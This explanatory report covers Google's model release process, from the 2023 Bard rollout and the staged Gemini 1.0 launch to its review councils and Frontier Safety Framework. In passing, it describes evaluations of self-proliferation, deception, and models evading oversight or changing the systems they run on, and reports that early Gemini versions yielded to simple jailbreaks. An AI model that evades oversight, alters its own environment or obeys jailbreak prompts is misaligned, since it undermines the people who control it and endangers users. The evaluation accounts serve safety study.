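# Eli Collins on responsible deployment and staged release at Google DeepMind

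## Eli Collins's role and the release process Google publishes

In March 2023, Eli Collins, then a vice president of research at Google, presented the chatbot Bard with Sissie Hsiao, a vice president of product. A month later, Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Collins presented the first Gemini models that December as vice president of product at the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind. His current post is unconfirmed. In May 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* introduced Doshi as the laboratory's product VP, but a large laboratory can have several, so Collins may still hold the same title.

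Collins has said little in public about how Google decides to release a model. His comments appear in company posts, press briefings and short interviews, usually with just a sentence or two on safety. His main points are that Google tests its systems before people use them and widens access step by step. More detail is available only in documents that Google issues in its own name.

Bard and Gemini are both built on language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and that write by repeating the prediction. The likely continuation is sometimes false, and when a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. Since users can type anything, no developer can list all the bad answers in advance, so testers also have to search for them. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find harmful behaviour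 before others do. Trusted testers are selected outsiders who get access before the public and report problems. In a staged release, the developer opens a system to successively larger groups and must be able to fix or stop it between steps.

### One model's route to the public

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's annual account of its AI safety work, uses Gemini 3 as its worked example. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, well after the launches Collins presented, so the process described below is the current one and may differ from the one Bard went through.

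The release process begins with written policies. Google staff and outside experts write rules on what Google's models should not produce, covering areas such as child safety, dangerous content and medical information. A separate Prohibited Use Policy applies to users. Google makes no decision about a particular model at this stage, but the policies define what will later count as a failure. The Prohibited Use Policy and the guidelines for the Gemini app are public.

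Testers then measure the model against those rules, partly through large sets of evaluations. Google reports that Gemini 3 flattered users less than its earlier models, better resisted prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document to hijack the model) and had stronger protection against misuse for cyberattacks. It also calls the tests the most comprehensive it had run on any of its models. Both claims are comparisons with Google's own earlier work, and they don't show how much testing would be enough. If a model tests badly, engineers normally try to fix it, which can mean retraining it on better examples, putting filters around it or changing its standing instructions.

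Red teams look for problems that the standard tests miss. The 2025 edition of Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* describes security teams that simulate real attacks on the system and content teams that try to make it produce harmful material. The content team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, across text, audio, images, video and agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Google also uses automated attacks to test more than people can by hand.

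Outside organizations do some of the testing. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3, and obtained assessments from the independent evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. These organizations see a model before the public does and can warn Google about it, but Google does not say that they can delay a launch.

That power lies with Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which, according to Google, "approves model releases". Reviewers check whether the guardrails, meaning the limits built into the product, address the risks found in testing or whether the model needs more of them, so a release could be stopped or delayed at this stage. Google's description of the forum doesn't include a list of members, a voting rule or an example of a model that the forum turned back. It also doesn't specify whether a product vice president, the post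 Collins held in December 2023, has a vote. The 2025 edition gives a little more detail about the people involved. Executives with expertise in responsible AI weigh the test results before making a launch decision, and they also oversee the frameworks and policies. The people who apply the rules can therefore change them, which may help the rules keep up with the technology but is a weak check on a company in a hurry.

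At launch, Google publishes a model card, its own summary of the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. For Gemini 3, it also published a report on the model's most severe risks and why it judged the model safe to deploy. Later disputes concern when such documents appeared and how much they contained.

Products that use an approved model go through their own reviews, some by central risk experts and some in forums for a particular kind of product. The requirements depend on what the product does and who will use it. For example, a product open to minors may need parental controls, and one that generates images or sound must mark their origin. When Google put Gemini into its Chrome browser as an agent, it added a second model that can block actions the user did not intend, and it made the agent ask a person before paying for anything or posting on social media.

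After launch, Google's staff and automated systems monitor usage logs, user feedback and social media for misuse and for faults that testing missed. Much of this information comes from complaints by outsiders, who see little of what Google concludes from it. Google does not specify who would order a withdrawal.

Google devotes little of its published process to staged release, the part closest to Collins's own remarks. In 2025 Google wrote that it "often" phases launches, with testing for specific audiences, and that teams "can" bring in trusted testers. In the 2026 edition, Google describes phasing its global expansion so that it has time to consider safety in each language and region. Google does not commit in either passage to a set of stages or to a result required before the next stage begins.

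The most thoroughly staged release in the 2026 report is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system first had to match doctors' findings on past cases. A large study of patients in India and Thailand followed, then European certification as a medical device, and local partners had to get clearance from regulators before clinics could use it. Someone outside Google could have blocked the system at several of these steps, which was not true of any step in Gemini 3's release.

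### What the councils add

The Launch Review forum is one of several bodies with similar names. Another, the Responsibility and Safety Council, is Google DeepMind's long-standing internal review group. In March 2026, the company's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, as the council's co-chairs. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams behind them. Its remit is wider than the forum's because it also covers research that may never become a product, but Google describes the council's role as evaluating and advising, and uses the word "approves" only for the forum.

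Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council. The council analyses extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most tasks, and recommends safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). A third group, the AGI Futures Council, makes recommendations on long-term questions. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

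In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave the laboratory for the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, adds that members feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work, and that Google refused some requests to transfer to teams staying behind. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products.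 Google's reasoning in 2024 supports the staff's concern, because if working near the developers helped then, moving away should make the team's work harder.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google has a more exact set of rules for the most dangerous abilities, called the Frontier Safety Framework. It sets out which abilities would make a model a severe risk and what has to happen before Google releases such a model. Google DeepMind lists four versions, from the first in May 2024 to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

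The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. The security level in the table concerns the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. The levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, to which Google added 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

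| Risk | Type of threshold | What the model does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | No fixed level |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Critical | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
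| Cyberattack | Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | No fixed level |
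| Acceleration of AI research | Critical | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Critical | Can replace any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind tests how close it comes to these levels. It sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, intending them to give warning before a model can reach a critical level between assessments. A later version needs a full new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. If a model stays below every threshold, Google DeepMind treats its severe risks as acceptable. If it reaches one, the developers add safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. If the model reaches a critical level, they must also write a safety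 case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the result.

Two provisions bear on staged release. Google DeepMind considers the size of a release when it estimates risk, because a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one. In a footnote, it also allows a low-risk release, for instance to a few trusted testers, without the full capability assessment if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. This applies even to a model that has reached a threshold, though at a critical level the safety case is still necessary. So the first stage of a release can come before the most important test. A reasonable argument for this is that a few vetted people can do limited damage and may find problems that the tests would miss. But Google has to judge that the risk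 is low before it has completed the assessment.

A more contestable rule lets Google DeepMind conclude that its own release adds little risk if a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

Version 3.1 covers who decides in a single paragraph on governance, which refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to escalation procedures. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the lower thresholds and stricter security but called the governance section "thin" and too reliant on internal judgment. The text supports this criticism, since even when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind only "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities.

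Google's later release of Gemini 4 Argon fits this scheme. On 30 September 2026, Google gave only a restricted group access to the model, then its most powerful, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has sections on trusted access and independent external testing.

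### The AI Principles before and after 2025

The forums and thresholds are based on the AI Principles, which Google adopted in June 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. In the original text, Google undertook to test AI in constrained environments, in appropriate cases, and to monitor it after deployment. Where it saw a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

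In February 2025 Google replaced this with a shorter text that dropped the list of excluded applications and had three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google kept the weighing of benefits and risks and made it central, describing the core of the Principles as pursuing AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google still promises testing, monitoring and human oversight, and still refers to international law and human rights. The change probably makes little practical difference for a consumer chatbot, because the old list would hardly have applied to one. But a reviewer who wants to stop a release now has to win an argument about risks and benefits, even for the few kinds of project that the old list ruled out.

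Collins's two 2023 launches fell under the older Principles and came before the first Frontier Safety Framework. The closest thing to a published process from that period is the statement Google DeepMind prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, between the two launches. The machine-generated summary in *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, mentions an oversight council, evaluations and red-teaming, and information sharing. Collins himself has spoken of testing, guardrails and access that widens in steps. Only company documents describe the Launch Review forum, the division of work among the councils and the capability thresholds.

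## Bard in 2023: a waitlist, built-in limits and a warning of errors

Google tested chatbots on its own employees for years before it offered one to the public. In 2020 it announced one called Meena, then judged it too risky to release, according to three people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report carried by Communications Today. In May 2021 it first showed LaMDA, the language model it would later use to build Bard. By January 2023 a small number of people had access to a LaMDA chatbot, according to a New York Times story in the Deccan Herald. OpenAI, a much smaller company, had by then released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public.

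### Who got access, and when

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to trusted testers the same day. A spokesperson told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the testers came from different parts of the world. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that Bard would run on a small version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and collect more feedback. Google would combine outside feedback with its own tests until the answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness", which Pichai did not define.

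Companywide testing of Bard did not begin until 14 February, five weeks before the public launch, according to Business Insider, which reported that Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours on it. He also asked them to rewrite the chatbot's bad answers. In his launch-day memo, which Newsio (2023) reproduced from CNBC, he said 80,000 employees and 10,000 trusted testers had tested Bard.

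On 20 March Google emailed Pixel Superfans, a club for enthusiasts of its phones. The invitation, printed in Android Authority's *Google is giving Pixel Superfans early access to its ChatGPT AI rival* (2023), offered members access "as soon as Bard launches". This was an early place in the queue rather than another stage of testing. The next day Google opened a waitlist in the United States and the United Kingdom, and sent similar invitations to other Pixel owners, users of its Nest home devices and subscribers to its Google One storage plan.

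Google would not disclose how many people it meant to admit, according to Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*. The software developer Simon Willison got in within a few hours, as did others he had talked to (Willison (2023), in *Google Bard is now live*). At that speed, Google could not have learned much from one group of users before it admitted the next.

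Bard changed over the following weeks. Google's first change log, dated 10 April and reprinted by Android Police, lists better maths and logic and more suggested searches. On 21 April Google turned on code writing, which it had disabled for the launch. Bailey (2023) wrote in *Bard now helps you code* that coding had been among users' top requests. On 10 May Google dropped the waitlist and opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories. In *What's ahead for Bard*, Hsiao (2023) credited user feedback for many of the improvements, though most of her examples were conveniences such as a dark theme and export buttons. She also listed more precise source citations, which would help readers check an answer.

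Google had also moved Bard from LaMDA to a more capable model, PaLM 2 (later replaced by Gemini models), shortly before the widest release, so testers' findings from February and March were about the old model. Hsiao did not specify a test result that Bard had to reach before Google could remove the waitlist.

No European Union country was among the 180. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission, Google's main privacy regulator in the EU, disclosed that Google had planned to launch Bard there that week without giving the regulator a detailed briefing or a data protection assessment, Silicon Republic reported. Google postponed the launch. Bard became available in the EU on 13 July, after Google had told users more about how it handled their data and given them more control over it, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). This is the clearest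 case in the rollout of Google delaying a release until it had fixed a problem, though the pressure came from outside the company and concerned privacy rather than false answers.

### The launch post and the limits it describes

Collins's main written statement on Bard is the launch post he signed with Sissie Hsiao, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023). They called Bard "an early experiment", cited Google's AI Principles as their guide, and warned that it could state false information with confidence. Their example was a list of easy houseplants in which Bard gave the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*.

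Google deliberately included the same kind of error in its demonstration for reporters. The warning was honest, and companies seldom advertise a product with its mistakes. The example was also very mild, since a wrong Latin name for a houseplant harms nobody.

Hsiao and Collins named one guardrail, a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, which they said would help keep Bard "helpful and on topic". An MIT Technology Review article, republished as SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), gives the technical reason for the cap, which is that language models are more likely to produce erratic responses as a conversation gets longer. Microsoft had seen this in February, when its Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and started arguments with users. Google did not disclose the exact limit, but planned to set it low and adjust it after feedback.

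The cap does not prevent a false first answer. A week after the launch, Liedtke (2023), in *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, spent several hours with Bard and saw none of the disturbing behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot. But Bard got his university wrong and credited him with jobs at three newspapers where he had not worked. A Google employee who had tested Bard, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, similarly said that it was dull and made false statements but did not behave erratically.

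Bard also offered several drafts of each answer. The post describes them as a choice of starting points for the user. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director, also gave MIT Technology Review a safety reason, which was that a single answer carries an unwarranted "sense of authoritativeness". Seeing three versions may remind users that the answers are guesses, but it doesn't show them which guess is right. When Liedtke asked for a story about Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, one draft said the jury convicted her on every charge. Another correctly gave four convictions but left out her four acquittals.

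The "Google it" button was meant to fill this gap by opening a search where users could check the answer. Krawczyk used it in a demonstration to confirm a street address that Bard had written into a party invitation. The button helps only users who already suspect a mistake, and a confident false answer gives users little reason to suspect one. In July 2023 Google's UK head, Debbie Weinstein, advised people to check what Bard told them in Search. Fortune (2023) noted that Bard's homepage included a warning about errors but not that advice.

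Google blocked some subjects altogether, so Bard refused to give medical information or help with illegal acts. Krawczyk explained that "Bard is not a doctor". Before the launch, employees had asked Bard how to land a plane and got advice that would end in a crash, and its answers on scuba diving could have caused serious injury or death. Bloomberg reported these cases in an investigation available in full in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Blocking subjects covers the dangers that developers think of in advance, but landing a plane and scuba diving don't fall under an obvious heading such as medicine or crime. It is unclear whether the version Google released still gave such answers.

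Calling Bard an "experiment" was itself a precaution, since it warned users to expect faults. Collins and Hsiao repeated the word several times to reporters. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, called it "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of customers while avoiding accountability. Similarly, employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of anything labelled an experiment. The label was accurate, given the state of the technology, but it did not correct any of Bard's errors.

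### Collins's two interviews and the "code red"

Collins spoke to two newspapers for the launch. The Washington Post's story, reprinted in the Portland Press Herald, paraphrases him as saying that Google had worked on this technology for years and that the recent intense interest would not influence its plans. He said, "We're pretty much marching down that path that we were on", and described that path as working out how to "responsibly deploy this at scale".

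Collins told the New York Times, in remarks that ExecutiveGov quoted, that Google was aware of the problems and that "we need to bring this to market responsibly". He added that, at the same time, "we see all the excitement in the industry" and among the people using such tools. He did not say that the excitement had moved the launch date, but he treated it as something for Google to weigh, which is hard to reconcile with plans that outside interest could not affect.

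Reports from inside Google suggest that its plans changed sharply. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google and that it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. The same month, management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build and release AI products, according to a New York Times report relayed by 9to5Google.

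The Times also saw a slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023 and for a version of Search with chatbot features. For the Search demonstration, Google prioritized factual accuracy and safety. For other products, it set a lower standard and would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of possible harms, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

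Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, took the message to the executives who reviewed advanced technology. He told them to fast-track AI projects because "This is the company priority", according to Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group. The Times reviewed a recording of her recounting this to her staff. Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. By February, an employee working on AI had told Fortune (2023) that project timelines had sped up.

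Google has disputed that it rushed Bard. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president in charge of Search, testified at the company's antitrust trial in October 2023 that Bard's mistakes did not show that it had rushed. She said the technology was young and made errors, which was why Google had been hesitant to release it. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* disputes her account by citing the dates. Microsoft invited journalists on 2 February to an event on 7 February, and Google announced Bard on 6 February, when it had nothing for the public to try. The dates don't prove a motive, but together with the code red they make coincidence unlikely.

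Collins's claim is most accurate about the technology. LaMDA was nearly two years old, and Google had been testing it on employees. The claim is wrong about the schedule and perhaps about the product. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he said that LaMDA was sentient, recalled that in autumn 2021 the company had not decided which product would use the model first, though the main candidates were Search and the voice assistant. If he is right, a separate chatbot was not the obvious next step in Google's earlier plans.

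### Too slow for some, too fast for others

Some employees thought Google had wasted its lead. It had done much of the underlying research, but OpenAI had been learning from public use of ChatGPT since November 2022. A former employee told Bloomberg that some of Google's own engineers could hardly get access to its best models before the code red. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, welcomed the changes that followed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that guardrails made large companies' tools less interesting and less capable than those of start-ups.

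The best argument on this side is that a developer cannot find every fault without real users. Pichai made this argument in the launch memo, writing that "Things will go wrong" but that user feedback was "critical to improving the product". The coding feature supports this, since users asked for it and got it within a month. The argument is weaker for dangerous advice, because a diver who follows a bad answer may be hurt before anyone at Google hears of it.

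In February, promotional material for Bard showed it giving a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, which gave those who thought the launch was rushed their first evidence. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in a day, a loss of about $100 billion. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, traces the error to a promotional video, though many accounts place it in a live demonstration. An error in a video is worse for Google, because its staff had time to check the clip. The fall in the share price is weaker evidence that the launch was rushed, because analysts were also asking whether Google was moving too slowly and losing ground to its competitors.

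The staff warnings, which Bloomberg reported in April 2023, are more serious. Its report drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. One tester had called Bard "a pathological liar". In February an employee wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Ethics staff said managers had told them not to get in the way of generative AI products. But others at Google believed that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals.

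Gennai had told her group in December that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100%, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Bard's scores are unknown.

In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. According to the Times's sources, she removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said she corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Collins was a vice president of research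 at the time, but neither outlet identifies him as one of those leaders.

The harshest details come from anonymous sources, but Gennai confirmed the main sequence of events, in which her team raised objections and leaders outside it made the decision. By her account, calling Bard an "experiment" also meant that the people assigned to study the risks no longer decided whether to launch it.

Google spokesman Brian Gabriel replied to Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles. Google also told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the objections may have affected the form of the launch, if not the decision to launch. The waitlist lasted seven weeks. When Hsiao announced its end, she promised to maintain "high standards for quality" but did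 not mention a new risk evaluation.

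## Gemini 1.0: smaller models released first, the largest held back for testing

Google announced its Gemini 1.0 models on 6 December 2023, almost seven months after it dropped Bard's waitlist. They came in three sizes: Nano, which could run on a phone; Pro, for general use; and Ultra, the largest and most capable. Google released Nano and Pro immediately and held Ultra back for more testing. Collins spoke to reporters at the launch. Google's Gemini Team also published a technical report, *Gemini* (2023), which readers can use to check some of what he said about safety.

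### Who got which model

The chief executives of Google and Google DeepMind set out the release schedule on launch day in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023). Google immediately added Pro to Bard, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories, and Nano to the Pixel 8 Pro phone, where it summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages. Developers and business customers could use Pro from 13 December. Google would offer Ultra only to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts until early 2024.

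The Bard upgrade left out the UK, the European Union and Switzerland. Sissie Hsiao, by then Bard's general manager, said Google was working with local regulators, but the company did not explain what was causing the delay.

Ultra reached the public on 8 February 2024 in Gemini Advanced, a subscription service that cost $19.99 a month after a free trial. *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced that the service was available in English in more than 150 countries and territories. Google also renamed Bard "Gemini" that day and removed the "Experiment" label from its website (9to5Google, *Google renames Bard to Gemini, launches paid ‘Gemini Advanced’ with Ultra 1.0*, 2024). A new phone app launched in the United States but was not yet available in Europe, according to the Greek news site Parianos Typos.

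With Gemini, Google limited how capable a model the public could use, whereas Bard's waitlist had limited how many people could use a single model. All Bard users in the countries covered got Pro at once, but only testers could use the model with the greatest potential for harm.

Holding back the strongest model makes the most sense for risks that grow with a model's ability, such as help with a cyberattack, because a handful of users could do serious damage. It does less to limit the harm from ordinary errors, which depends mainly on how many people see them. Google could learn only a limited amount about Ultra from the public's use of Pro, since a more capable model may fail in ways that a weaker one cannot.

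The nine-week wait had other reasons besides safety. Hassabis told the technology newsletter Platformer that Ultra was "kind of in beta", and that Google was both checking its safety and looking for ways to improve it. Andy Thurai, an outside analyst at Constellation Research, blamed the delay on safety concerns, general readiness and especially trouble with questions in languages other than English. He added that Google did not want another fiasco like Bard's (SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts first Gemini generative AI model* (2023)).

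### Collins's remarks at the launch

Collins said at the launch event that Gemini had undergone "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model", according to Popular Science's *Google announces Gemini, its ‘multimodal’ answer to ChatGPT*. Pichai and Hassabis used almost the same words in their post, so this was probably a prepared company line rather than Collins's own assessment.

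Like Google's later claim about Gemini 3, this claim compares the model only with the company's own earlier work. It leaves out what the tests found and how rivals tested their models. It also refers to Gemini as a whole, although Google was still testing Ultra.

Collins was more candid about hallucination. *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as saying that Google had made "a ton of progress" on factuality and that Gemini was its most factual model, but that factuality was still "an unsolved research problem". Other coverage has "unresolved" instead of "unsolved". He also told reporters, "I am in awe of what it's capable of".

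The launch-day version of *Gemini* reports that human checkers judged 3.4% of Pro's answers to a set of factual questions inaccurate, compared with 7.9% for a version without special training in factuality. When a question could not be answered, for instance because it rested on a false premise, Pro acknowledged the problem about 69% of the time, while the version without the training never did. This is progress, but Google was comparing two versions of Pro, so the figures don't show that Gemini was more accurate than Google's earlier models. Google gave no result for Ultra on these tests.

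Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told Time that the laboratory had held back an earlier chatbot, Gopher, because it often gave false answers (*Google DeepMind Unveils Its Most Powerful AI Offering Yet*). By December 2023, Google was prepared to release a model with the same kind of fault and warn people about it.

Casey Newton of Platformer asked Collins whether Gemini had shown any novel capabilities. In *Google unveils Gemini*, Newton wrote that Collins "basically told me, 'stay tuned.'" Hassabis answered the same question more fully a few hours later, saying that he expected some new capabilities and that testing Ultra was partly meant to find them. That is a good argument for holding Ultra back, because testers can't design a safety test for an ability nobody has noticed yet.

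While Google held Ultra back, the public had to rely on the company's own account of what its best model could do. That account included a misleading demonstration video, which seemed to show Gemini talking with a person in real time about what it saw, including a sketch of a duck. The video's description disclosed that Google had cut delays and shortened answers. In a separate post, Google explained that Gemini had received still images and written prompts, as Popular Science reported. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz revised *Gemini 1.0*, his review of the launch, because he had not at first appreciated "how fake" the demonstration was. The video was a reason to be careful with claims that outsiders could not check, including those about safety testing, though the editing did not make Gemini any less safe.

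### How Google tested Gemini

On launch day, Google described the kinds of safety tests it used but published almost no results apart from the factuality figures. In a footnote to *Gemini*, it promised more detail before Ultra's general release. When Ultra came out, Hsiao pointed readers to an updated version of the report, which is much fuller, particularly on Ultra and Gemini Advanced.

The process started with an impact assessment, a written forecast of the good and harm a model might do. A Google DeepMind team prepared it, and the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it. The assessment covered violent, sexual and hateful content, dangers to children, unfair portrayals of social groups, and misuse for surveillance. The council also set targets for the tests in areas such as child safety. Google did not publish the targets, so readers cannot tell how demanding they were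 or whether the models met them.

Developers tested Gemini throughout training to see whether their changes were helping. But developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on such tests without making it safer in general. A group outside the development team therefore ran assurance tests. It withheld the test data from the developers and gave them only general findings, so that nobody could train the model to the test.

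Google tested the safety of text responses with hostile prompts in 12 languages. It reported that policy violations had fallen over time and that medical advice and harassment had the most room for improvement, but it did not publish the rates. Early versions also wrote captions that violated the policies when testers gave them hostile images and questions. Safety training on text alone had not worked for requests that included a picture, so Google had to create separate training examples for such requests. A good safety result in one medium is therefore weak evidence of safety in another.

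Gemini's average bias score was close to zero, on a scale from -1 to 1, on a test of social stereotypes in question answering. Google acknowledged that most of its stereotype tests had become too easy, with models scoring close to 99% accuracy. It also found that the models did worse on pictures from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe.

Google also tested for abilities that could enable large-scale harm. It had not yet published its Frontier Safety Framework, so it had no public threshold for which results would stop a release.

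| Ability | What the testers did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Set hacking puzzles and asked models to find flaws in source code | Ultra solved some entry-level puzzles; all models struggled with longer ones and were poor at finding flaws |
| Persuasion and deception | Had models talk one-to-one with human participants | Mixed, with some successes |
| Self-proliferation | Gave agents tasks related to acquiring resources and improving themselves | Not close to succeeding on most tasks |
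| Situational awareness | Gave models a reason to examine and change the systems they ran on | Generally did not notice the opportunity without hints |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Asked 50 hostile questions on each of the last three subjects and more than 360 questions on chemical hazards | Unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

These findings are plausible for models of that period. But the report has no scores for them, so an outsider can't tell how close a "mixed" result is to a worrying one, or measure how much a later model has changed.

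The red teams found more obvious problems. Early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and complied with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google said it had addressed these problems in later versions. When red teams tested a December 2023 version of Ultra, they still found weaknesses across several policy areas with little effort, and more of their attacks succeeded when they tried harder. Google did not publish these success rates either.

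For Gemini Advanced, 164 Google testers in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations. Google also opened the product to its employees, and tens of thousands of them tried it in the first 14 hours. Because these employees used the finished product, including its filters, they could find faults that tests of the model alone would miss.

### What outside testers saw

Google gave a small number of independent groups access to a December 2023 version of Ultra for several weeks. The groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, on subjects including cyberattacks, weapons and bias. Some could turn off part of the safety filtering, but none could examine the model's weights or training data. The technical report doesn't name the groups or include their findings. Collins praised Gemini's evaluations on 6 December, when weeks of outside testing on a December version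 could hardly have been complete.

Google also collected feedback on Gemini Advanced from 120 selected users, another 50 experienced users and a group of security testers. The report describes outside testing in detail only for Ultra and Gemini Advanced. Google released Pro first, and far more people could use it in December, but there was less published evidence about it from outside testers. This is defensible if Pro was much less dangerous than Ultra.

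At the launch, Hassabis said Google and the UK's new AI Safety Institute were discussing how the institute might test Ultra. The talks did not cover Pro or Nano, because the planned tests were for the most advanced models. The technical report does not show whether the institute tested Ultra before release, because Google did not name its outside testers. In a 2025 statement about a later release, Google said that the institute tests its models (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025)).

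### RealToxicityPrompts

In their launch post, Pichai and Hassabis named one safety benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it by taking about 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cutting each one in half. A language model receives the first half and continues it. Another program, Perspective API, then estimates the probability that the continuation is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

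About 22,000 of the openings are toxic and 77,000 are harmless. The harmless ones test whether a model produces abusive language without provocation. When GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continued each opening 25 times, it produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. The benchmark measures abusive language and most of its inputs are harmless, although Popular Science described it as a collection of problematic inputs for assessing political and demographic bias.

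Gehman and colleagues warn that the scoring program depends too much on swear words and slurs, so it can miss subtle prejudice. It also tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". The benchmark isn't designed to detect falsehoods or dangerous advice, and a politely worded guide to making a weapon could get a low toxicity score. It covers only English, and it tests how a model finishes a sentence from the web rather than how it answers a user's question.

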